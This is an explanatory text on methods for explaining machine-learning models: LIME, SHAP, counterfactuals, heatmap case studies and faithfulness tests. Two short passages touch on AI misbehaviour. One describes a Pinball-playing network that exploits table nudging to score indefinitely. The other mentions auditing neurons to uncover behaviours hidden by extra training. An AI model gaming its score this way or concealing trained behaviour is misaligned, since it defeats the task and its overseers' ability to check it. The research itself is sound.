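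Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no weighted sum will be faithful if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case being explained. They suggested reporting how well the sum fits the model, which would at least warn the reader. The choice of parts can also rule out the right explanation. For example, a list of important patches can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the whole picture is sepia.

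The width σ matters even with a single feature. The earlier lender deducts a point for each £1,000 of debt up to £10,000 and nothing beyond that. For an applicant who owes £12,000, a narrow neighbourhood might contain debts from £11,000 to £13,000. The deduction is ten points throughout, so LIME's estimate of the effect of debt is zero. A wide neighbourhood might contain debts of £0, £6,000, £12,000, £18,000 and £24,000, with deductions of 0, 6, 10, 10 and 10. With equal weights, the best-fitting straight line shows the score falling by 0.4 points per £1,000. Both answers describe the model correctly at their own scale, but the applicant wouldn't know which scale the lender had used.

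Real data show the same problem. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel et al. (2022) explained a wine classifier and got a coefficient of zero for every feature at a width of 0.1. Increasing the width from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that a coefficient can even change sign, so that a feature that counted for the applicant now counts against them. It recommends large widths because they give more stable explanations, but when the width is large enough, every variant has nearly the same weight and the explanation is no longer very local. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) shows that some settings can give a zero coefficient to a feature that matters.

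*BayLIME* (2020) reports that there is no effective way to find the best width, so people try several and see which one gives an explanation that makes sense. This is a poor procedure for a validator, because it favours explanations that match what the validator already believes.

LIME generates its variants at random, so two runs can produce different coefficients. Drawing more variants reduces this noise, and Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME fairly robust to it. The explanation also depends on what replaces a missing part of the input, and a larger sample doesn't change that. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations with eight different fill colours, and for ResNet-50 the explanations agreed with one another little more than random ones would.

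### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players in 1953. To explain a model, one treats the features as players and the score as the winnings. Features join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the score when it joins. The change can depend on which features joined earlier, so the *Shapley value* averages over all possible orders:

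φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the loan model, income comes first in two of the six orders, second after debt in one, second after time in the job in one, and last in two.

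Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, called their version *SHAP*, for Shapley additive explanations. They considered explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, a form that LIME and LRP share. They proved that only Shapley values have three properties together:

- The attributions, plus a starting value, add up to the model's output.
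- A feature that is missing from the input gets no credit.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution doesn't fall.

The proof takes v as given, but someone has to decide what the score is when only the debt is known, because a loan model can't run with income left blank. The usual solution is to fill in other people's incomes and average the resulting scores, which makes those people the baseline. For a weighted sum, each attribution is then the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline group's average value, as with integrated gradients.

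*Kernel SHAP* estimates these values with LIME's procedure but different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues chose LIME's weights by judgement, whereas Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values, so users do not have to choose a width. Variants that keep very few or very many features get the most weight. With ten features, a variant that keeps only one has 70 times the weight of a variant that keeps five.

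### Features that go together

When features are correlated, there are two ways to fill in a missing one. The first ignores the correlation and draws values from everyone. It can create a 25-year-old who has held a job for 30 years, and the model may behave oddly on such a person, as ResNet-50 did with black squares. The second draws only from people who match the applicant on the known features. This keeps the invented cases realistic, but it can assign importance to a feature that the model never uses.

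Suppose a model gives 1 point for a high income and ignores postcode. Half of all applicants have a high income, but 90% of those in the wealthier half of postcodes do. One applicant has a high income and lives in a wealthy postcode.

| | Breaking the correlation | Respecting it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only income known | 1 | 1 |
| Only postcode known | 0.5 | 0.9 |
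| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of income** | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Shapley value of postcode** | 0 | 0.2 |

In the right-hand column, postcode adds 0.4 when it joins first, because it makes a high income likely, and nothing when it joins second, so its average is 0.2. Income adds 0.5 when it joins first and 0.1 when it joins second, so its average is 0.3.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by averaging the model's output over the values that missing features are likely to take given the known ones. As a shortcut, they suggest assuming that features are independent, which means averaging over the missing features without regard to the known ones. Two programs can therefore both report "SHAP values" for the same applicant, with one showing that postcode affected the prediction and the other showing that it did not.

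For a refusal letter, breaking the correlation seems the better choice, because American lenders must name factors they actually scored, and this lender didn't score postcode. Someone looking for indirect discrimination may prefer to keep the correlation, because they want to know whether the score varies with postcode or ethnicity through other features. But a value of 0.2 doesn't show whether the model uses postcode itself or a feature correlated with it.

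### Counterfactual explanations

To find a counterfactual explanation, such as the extra £2,000 of income that would have got the applicant the loan, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell set out an optimisation problem in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Given a case x and a desired score y′, they look for a nearby case x′ that gets that score:

x′ = arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

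The first term penalises missing the desired score, and the second penalises moving away from the original case. A program solves for x′ repeatedly, increasing λ until the score is close enough. The paper uses a gradient-based optimiser, but the definition doesn't depend on one. If the model has only a few features, an examiner could search by trial and error.

The distance d determines which changes count as small. The paper suggests

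d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which measures how far people typically are from the median. Dividing by it puts pounds of income and years in a job on a comparable scale. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones favours solutions that change few features, and such solutions are easier to explain.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell tried their method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score. With plain squared distances, the method suggested impossible values. Race, which the data record as 0 or 1, came out as 0.3 for one student and −1.0 for another. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, the method proposed earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. The distance they recommend gave usable answers, such as "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have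 an average predicted score".

For both Black students in the sample, the counterfactual included being white, which shows that the network's prediction depended on race. The same network scored the white students, but their counterfactuals did not mention race, so a counterfactual that leaves out a feature is no evidence that the feature doesn't matter.

The explanation may describe a person who could exist but whom the applicant can't become, such as someone younger or of another race. The method also changes each feature separately, even though another year in a job often brings a higher income. The paper defends this simplification because an error in someone's file can affect one entry and leave the others alone, and because an accurate causal model of all the features would be very hard to build. This defence is good if the applicant wants to check the data, but weaker if they want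 advice on what to do next.

The nearest counterfactual is usually useless for images, because a change too small for a person to notice can flip a classifier's answer. Researchers call such changes *adversarial perturbations*. The paper suggested that counterfactuals would not be reliable for images until researchers could better describe which pictures are realistic.

Several counterfactuals can also be equally near. The loan applicant scored −0.2 and needed 0. Another £2,000 of income would have been enough, and so would another year in the job, or about £667 less debt. Suppose the median absolute deviations are £8,000 for income, four years for time in the job and £2,000 for debt. The distances are then 0.25, 0.25 and 0.33. Income and time in the job tie, though the applicant may find it much easier to wait a year than to get a raise. If the deviation for debt were £1,000 larger, reducing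 debt would be the nearest change.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, which their method can find by starting the search from different random points. If the lender gives only one, it decides which reason the applicant hears. A counterfactual can also go out of date if the lender retrains its model before the applicant reapplies.

### Two models with the same attributions

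Two hypothetical lenders each check whether an applicant has a steady job (a) and low debt (b). The first approves only if a AND b hold, and the second approves if a OR b holds. An applicant who meets both conditions has the input (1, 1), and both lenders approve. The baseline is (0, 0), an applicant who meets neither.

In the AND model, the first condition added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. In the OR model, the first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. Each condition comes first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½ in both models.

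The counterfactuals differ because the first lender would refuse the applicant if they lost either the job or the low debt, while the second would refuse only if they lost both. They also differ for a refused applicant who meets neither condition, who would need two improvements to satisfy the first lender but only one to satisfy the second. Yet this applicant's Shapley values, measured from (1, 1), are (−½, −½) for both lenders.

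| Method, for the applicant at (1, 1) | AND | OR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley values | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Occlusion | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| LIME, all four variants weighted equally | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| LIME, weight ¼ after one change and 1/16 after two | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Smallest change that flips the answer | Lose either one | Lose both |

Occlusion distinguishes the models, but its attributions sum to 2 for AND and 0 for OR, while the score is 1 in both cases. LIME's attributions lie between those of the other two methods and move towards occlusion's as the neighbourhood shrinks. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) argues that this happens in general.

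The two conditions play identical roles in each model, so any method that treats them alike, not just Shapley's formula, must give them equal numbers. If the numbers have to add up to 1, each must be ½. In 2019, Samek and Müller called heatmaps "first-order" information because heatmaps can't show how features combine. In neuroscience, for example, this makes it hard to tell whether a group of brain regions works as a network.

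One more number is enough to separate the two lenders:

interaction of a and b = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

The interaction between the two conditions is +1 for AND, where each condition needs the other, and −1 for OR, where each makes the other unnecessary. But a model with 20 features has 190 pairs and far more groups of three or more, so a complete account soon becomes too long to read. A counterfactual avoids this by describing only one way to change the answer. It doesn't show how much each feature contributed, and for the AND lender it describes only one of two equally near changes.

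### Costs and current use

Probing a model from outside requires running it many times. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 variants of an input to explain a prediction by a model made of 1,000 decision trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes. Computers are faster now, but a validator who wanted to explain 1,000 refusals with 5,000 variants each would still need five million runs, and a supplier might charge for each one.

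Exact Shapley values need even more computation, because each extra feature doubles the number of feature sets to evaluate. Fifteen features have 32,768 sets, and 30 have more than a billion. Kernel SHAP therefore uses only a sample of them. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) calls SHAP very time-consuming and lists versions for particular kinds of model, including TreeSHAP for decision trees and DeepSHAP for neural networks. These are faster because they use the model's structure, so an examiner who can't see inside the model can't use them.

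Even so, SHAP is widely used. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that in the 2024 British survey, the most common explanation methods among financial firms were SHAP and feature importance, which ranks features by their overall effect. They also cite 2025 guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, under which an insurer might be allowed to use a complex system only alongside tools such as Shapley values or LIME.

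The guidance includes a sample explanation for customers that attributes 40% of the impact on a premium to driving history, 30% to the type of vehicle and 20% to location. The effect of changing the car may depend on location and driving history, so these percentages don't show that a different car would cut the premium by up to 30%, although a customer could easily read them that way. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals may suit ordinary consumers better. For this customer, a quote for the same policy with a different car would show directly how the premium would change.

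## What explanations revealed about trained models

By 2019 researchers had used explanation methods to find several models that were right for the wrong reasons. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, including Samek and Müller, reported the fullest set of cases in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). They applied LRP to image classifiers and to networks that play video games. In some cases they only read the heatmaps. In others they also changed the input to check whether the model's answer changed as they expected from the heatmap, which is much better evidence.

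### Horses with a source tag

The team compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a popular benchmark of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that describes many small patches of a picture, summarises them for the whole picture and for seven parts of it, and takes a weighted sum of the results. The two did about equally well on horses: the network's average precision was 81.6% and the Fisher vector classifier's was 80.5%.

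The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's mostly highlighted a small line of text in the lower left corner that gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag, in both the training and test data, so using it improved the test score. Apparently nobody had noticed the tag in almost a decade.

The heatmap suggested that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, and two image edits confirmed it. When the team removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse.

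Heatmaps also suggested that the Fisher vector classifier recognised boats by the water below them. Boats that blocked the view of the water counted as evidence against "boat". The classifier labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane". The shipwreck result is weaker evidence than the edits to the tag, because a photo of a wreck differs from an ordinary boat picture in many ways. However, the team also reports that removing the background made the classifier perform worse.

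Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the network avoided these shortcuts. The network had already been trained on a much larger image collection, which included zebras and sorrel horses. And the Fisher vector classifier keeps separate statistics for each part of the picture, so it can easily exploit a tag that always appears in the same corner.

### Pinball and Breakout

The game-playing networks learned by trial and error from the score, and one of them played Atari's *Video Pinball* better than people do. After long training, its heatmaps showed almost no relevance on the flippers, the paddles that keep the ball in play. When the team watched the games, they saw that the network steered the ball entirely by nudging the table. It sent the ball through a passage at the top right exactly four times, which earns an extra ball, then moved it to the left side, where it could score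 indefinitely. It never nudged hard enough to trigger a tilt in the game, though the same nudging would probably have tilted a real pinball machine.

The recorded play confirms that the network didn't use the flippers. A log of its button presses would have shown this too, although Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that heatmaps reveal such behavior after far fewer games. Erasing the flippers from the screen would have tested the heatmap more directly.

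For *Breakout*, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the team measured how relevance shifted during training. They trained six networks, saved each one 200 times along the way, and computed heatmaps for the same 1,000 frames every time. For each object they calculated

relative relevance = (relevance on object / total relevance) × (area of frame / area of object)

For networks learning to play Breakout, each object's value was its share of the relevance divided by its share of the frame, so a ball that took up 1% of the frame and received 10% of the relevance would have a value of 10. The ball became relevant first and the paddle a little later. Relevance grew on the tunnels at the sides of the wall after 40 to 50 rounds of training, about when the networks began digging them, and levelled off around round 80. A tunnel lets the ball bounce around above the bricks and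 score quickly. Maps made from plain gradients did not respond to the tunnels.

The timing fits, but nobody edited the frames to test whether the tunnels affected the networks' moves. The team also used LRP's positive-only rule, and Sixt and colleagues later showed that the maps it produces can become almost independent of the output they are supposed to explain. The effect may be small here because the networks have only five layers, but the maps could still partly show what the early layers detect rather than what determines the next move.

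### Sorting heatmaps with SpRAy

Reading heatmaps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, in this case 20 × 20 cells.
3. Link each heatmap to the few that resemble it most, and use these links to form clusters.
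4. Estimate how many clusters there are from the *eigenvalues* of the network of links.
5. Have a person inspect each cluster and work out what its pictures have in common.

The fourth step uses a matrix L = D − W. W records the strength of the link between every two heatmaps, and D has each heatmap's total link strength on its diagonal. L has one zero eigenvalue for each completely separate cluster. For example, four heatmaps that form two pairs, each joined by a link of strength 1, give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins one heatmap from each pair, the eigenvalues become about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. The large jump after the second value still indicates two clusters.

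For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, SpRAy found four clusters, which the team interpreted as four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting the source tag in upright pictures
- detecting hurdles and other equipment from riding events
- detecting the source tag in wide pictures

Two of these are the same strategy. SpRAy compares where the relevance lies rather than what is there, so it can split one cue into two clusters. It could presumably also merge two cues that appear in the same place.

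SpRAy also revealed a flaw in the neural network that people had missed when they read its heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network needed square pictures, so the software padded them by repeating their edge pixels. For an aeroplane in a clear sky, this added smooth blue bands at the top and bottom. One small cluster of aeroplane heatmaps had strong relevance on these bands.

The team tested this by making the pictures square in other ways. On average, every alternative lowered the aeroplane score. Random noise lowered it most, while sky-blue bands lowered it less than cropping did. In pictures without aeroplanes, adding bands of a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score, especially at the top and bottom. These results confirm the artefact over thousands of pictures, and they don't depend on the accuracy of the heatmaps because the test uses only the network's scores. However, the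 network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves to recognise them.

### Wolves, huskies and a classifier built to fail

In the most famous example from these years, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies, to see whether people would notice. They picked 20 training pictures by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, using features from an early layer of a Google network. On 60 more pictures, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The example is often misreported. Samek and Müller, for instance, wrote in 2019 that "current deep neural networks" tell wolves from huskies mainly by the snow in the picture.

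Ribeiro and colleagues then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The classifier got eight right but misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, then answered them again after seeing the same pictures with LIME explanations.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
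| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study shows that explanations can help people recognise a planted flaw, but it did not measure how often ordinary networks have such flaws. No comparison group saw the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from the second look. Snow is also an easy cue to guess, and almost half the students had thought of it before seeing the explanations.

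A less famous experiment in the same paper used a flaw that was already in the data. A classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right 94.0% of the time on its own test set, but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. It relied on things like authors' names and message headers. When a version was trained without many of these words, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the original test set but rose to 69.0% on the web pages. Most people who saw explanations of both classifiers chose the one that did better on the web pages, though they weren't machine-learning experts. Other volunteers improved the original classifier by deleting words that seemed irrelevant. An explanation of a text classifier can name the cue directly, which a heatmap can't do.

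### Units and concepts

Two methods try to supply the missing names. *Network dissection*, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, labels the individual units of an image network. It needs pictures in which people have outlined concepts such as "lamp" or "grass". For each unit, it marks the places where the activation is unusually high and compares them with the outlines:

overlap = area in both / area in either

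If the unit's area covers 40 cells, the lamps cover 60 and they share 20, together they cover 80 cells and the overlap is 20/80 = 0.25. The method calls a unit a detector of its best-matching concept if the overlap over the whole collection exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, so a "lamp unit" may respond to many other things. The label also doesn't show whether the network uses the unit for a particular decision.

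*TCAV*, short for testing with concept activation vectors, connects a concept to the output. Been Kim and colleagues published it in 2018. The user collects examples of a concept, such as striped patterns, along with random pictures. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer, which gives a direction v that points towards "striped". For each picture of a zebra, TCAV then calculates

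sensitivity = (gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activations) · v

With a gradient of (2, −1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity. It gives a global explanation in words people chose, but it can only test concepts someone has thought of.

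### Cues that nobody suspects

An examiner who already suspects that a model relies on the tag can test for it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the examiner has no such suspicion. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as a cue that always appeared with one class. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue to other pictures made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if no cue shifted more than 10%.

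Heatmap similarity was scored on a scale where 1 means identical and random pictures score near 0. When the flawed model was given tagged hand X-rays, maps from three gradient methods scored 0.65 to 0.67 against a perfect map of the tag, and guided backpropagation scored 0.81. So the methods could find a visible cue when the examiner supplied pictures that contained it, but all of them had trouble with the blur.

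The maps also gave false alarms. For a normal model that ignored the tag, maps of tagged X-rays still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for similarity to the perfect map of the tag. Guided backpropagation again scored highest, as expected if it mostly redraws the picture, including the tag.

On X-rays without the tag, the three gradient methods gave somewhat different maps for the flawed and normal models, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. That difference could in principle warn an examiner, but an examiner usually has only one model and no normal version to compare it with, and a map of an untagged X-ray can't highlight the tag. TCAV gave fewer false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them. If the examiner tested only medical concepts, the flawed model looked like the normal one.

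Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants knew about possible false cues. The table gives the median answers. "Training examples" means a list of the training pictures that most influenced the prediction.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
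| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people more hesitant about the flawed model, lowering its rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. But only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation on unknown cues, and reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some may be effective.

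The horse-tag finding doesn't contradict Adebayo and colleagues, because the tag was visible in a fifth of the pictures. Someone who reads ten random horse heatmaps has about an 89% chance of seeing at least one with the tag. If only 1% of the pictures had it, the chance would be about 10%. SpRAy makes detection more likely by going through every picture, but the cue must recur in the data and appear in a recognisable place.

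Some cues aren't confined to one part of an image. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which can affect an entire X-ray. Marcus Badgeley and colleagues, who reported the case in 2019, showed this by testing the network on patients with and without fractures who were alike in their personal details and in how the hospital had scanned them. The network did no better than chance. A bank's validator could do something similar by comparing applicants who differ in whether they repaid but are alike in a suspicious feature. The validator would still have to suspect the feature first, but the feature wouldn't have to be visible in a heatmap.

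In 2025, Jacob Kauffmann and colleagues found Clever Hans behaviour in unsupervised models, which learn from data without labels. Developers often build other systems on these models, so one flaw can spread to many products. In tests on medical and industrial images, systems built this way lost accuracy after plausible changes to the data.

### Can people read single neurons?

If people could read a network's individual units, or neurons, directly, they might find a cue without having to name it first. For several years, most researchers thought this was unrealistic for language models. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to unrelated things. The usual remedy was a *sparse autoencoder*, a second model that re-expresses the network's activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. People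 then study the second model, so there is again a risk that it misrepresents the first.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence. One famous neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that 2–4% remain unexplained. The figure depends on what counts as one job and whether one includes weak activations, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

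Other work from 2026 had similar findings. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation involves about as few neurons as sparse-autoencoder features. In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model and tested them. Given only a description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, new text written from the description activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

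Such tests matter because a sensible-sounding label is weak evidence. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collect cases in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* in which common methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.)

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working with Anthropic, examined what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it, and switched neurons off to check. One neuron added "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

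Not everyone accepts the larger claim. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work. These positions may be compatible, since someone can understand most of a machine's parts without knowing how they work together.

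The number of neurons involved is also a problem. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, a person would need some way to summarise thousands of labels to explain a single decision.

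Neurons may already be useful for finding unsuspected behaviour. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of models before and after extra training. The differences helped an auditor find behaviours that the extra training had hidden in the models. This method addresses the problem Adebayo and colleagues posed more directly than testing a list of concepts does, but the auditor needs the weights of both versions.

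## How to test whether an explanation is faithful

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed one heatmap for one model when they pasted a source tag onto a picture of a sports car and the classifier labelled the image a horse. A bank's validator needs to know whether a method's explanations are *faithful* in general, meaning that they reflect what the model computes. Nobody has correct explanations to compare them with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need a method to estimate it.

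Researchers test an explanation by checking for results they would expect if it were faithful. Each test adds its own assumption, and some of these assumptions are wrong.

### Removing pixels, pointing at objects, adding numbers

In their 2019 survey, Samek and Müller called pixel removal a popular measure of a heatmap's quality. The tester replaces the highest-ranked pixels, then the next highest, and records how far the model's score falls each time. Suppose a network scores a photograph 0.9 for "cat". Removing pixels in heatmap A's order lowers the score to 0.5 and then 0.2, while heatmap B's order lowers it to 0.8 and then 0.6. The average decline is 0.55 for A and 0.2 for B, so A is the better heatmap by this measure. Samek and Müller recommend replacing pixels with random noise to keep the comparison fair.

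They also admit that someone could design a method specifically to score well on this test. Occlusion is already close to being one, because it ranks parts of the image by how much the model's score falls when they are masked, which is also what the test measures. A more serious problem, which also affects occlusion maps, is that the score may fall only because masking has made the image unusual.

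In the *pointing game*, the tester checks whether the brightest point of the heatmap lies on the object that the model is supposed to recognise. This assumes that the model uses the object to make its prediction. The horse classifier relies on the source tag instead, so a faithful heatmap would fail the test and one that wrongly highlighted the horse would pass. Samek and Müller raise this objection. A low score can mean a bad explanation or a bad model, and the test doesn't show which.

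Toy tasks can test an explanation because the right explanation is known in advance. Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman, Müller and Samek had a network read a sequence of numbers and add or subtract two of them. The other numbers were random, so an accurate network must have used those two, and a faithful explanation should assign them relevance that follows their values. However, a method that passes this test might still fail on a network that reads X-rays.

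### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses on images with pixels removed just because they look unlike its training data. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But when they trained new networks on images altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images had therefore survived, and the original network failed because it hadn't been trained on such images.

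Their test, *remove-and-retrain* (ROAR), repairs this flaw:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the damaged training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the damaged test images. The better the heatmaps, the further it should fall.

On ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, three of the best-known methods, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, did worse than a random ranking of the pixels at every level of removal. Ordinary SmoothGrad also did worse than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why these two did better, but noticed that they tended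 to remove whole objects.

A drawback of retraining is that it produces a different model from the one being explained. Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's debt but not monthly repayments, which carry almost the same information. A faithful explanation ranks debt as the most important feature. When the tester removes debt and retrains, the new model uses repayments instead and accuracy barely falls, so the correct explanation scores badly. Hooker and colleagues accept that redundancy can hide an important feature, so they test several levels of removal. They consider a sharp fall in accuracy good evidence for a method, but find the absence of a fall harder to interpret.

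*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test's scores are also consistently biased towards blurry maps. This might partly explain why the two methods related to SmoothGrad scored well, since removing a solid region leaves the network fewer neighbouring pixels from which to guess what is missing.

The test also takes a lot of computation. The main experiment required 1,350 training runs, with five networks for each combination of 18 methods, five levels and three datasets. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used a dataset of much smaller images because the test would have taken too much computation on ImageNet. Integrated gradients did poorly on the smaller images too, even though it satisfies the axioms its inventors chose it for. Grad-CAM was among the best.

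### Destroying what the network has learned

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) is based on the idea that if a heatmap shows what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning.

They did this with two tests. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting with the top layer and working down until every layer was random. Randomising single layers gave similar results. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only have memorised its images, and it does no better than chance on new ones.

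Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared the heatmaps before and after with four measures: the correlation between the pixels' rankings with signs kept, the same correlation with signs dropped, the structural similarity index (SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two images look), and a comparison of the edges in the two maps.

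| Method | When the weights became random |
| --- | --- |
| Gradients | The map changed (pass) |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed (pass) |
| Guided backpropagation | No change, however many layers were random (fail) |
| Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the two methods above | No change (fail) |
| Integrated gradients; gradient times input | The outline stayed, but the signs changed (mixed) |

The results were similar when the network was trained on shuffled labels. Gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially. Guided backpropagation changed somewhat, but it still marked most of the digit as evidence, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

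A four-pixel example shows the cause of the mixed result. If the pixel values are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the trained network's gradients are 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, gradient times input gives 0, 0, 0.2 and −0.4. Randomising the weights might change the gradients to −0.1, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.6, which makes the attributions 0, 0, −0.3 and 0.6. The two maps rank the pixels identically if signs are ignored, but in reverse order if they are kept. The black background stays at zero whatever the weights are, so the shape of the digit remains visible. On Inception v3, a bird was still recognisable in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the signed correlation dropped to about zero almost at once.

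Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, confirmed this by leaving out the multiplication in integrated gradients, which roughly halved the similarity index. They also found that, even with the multiplication, integrated gradients did respond to random weights in a language model that classified sentences as positive or negative. In text, a program represents each word as a long list of numbers and adds up their attributions, so no visible outline carries over.

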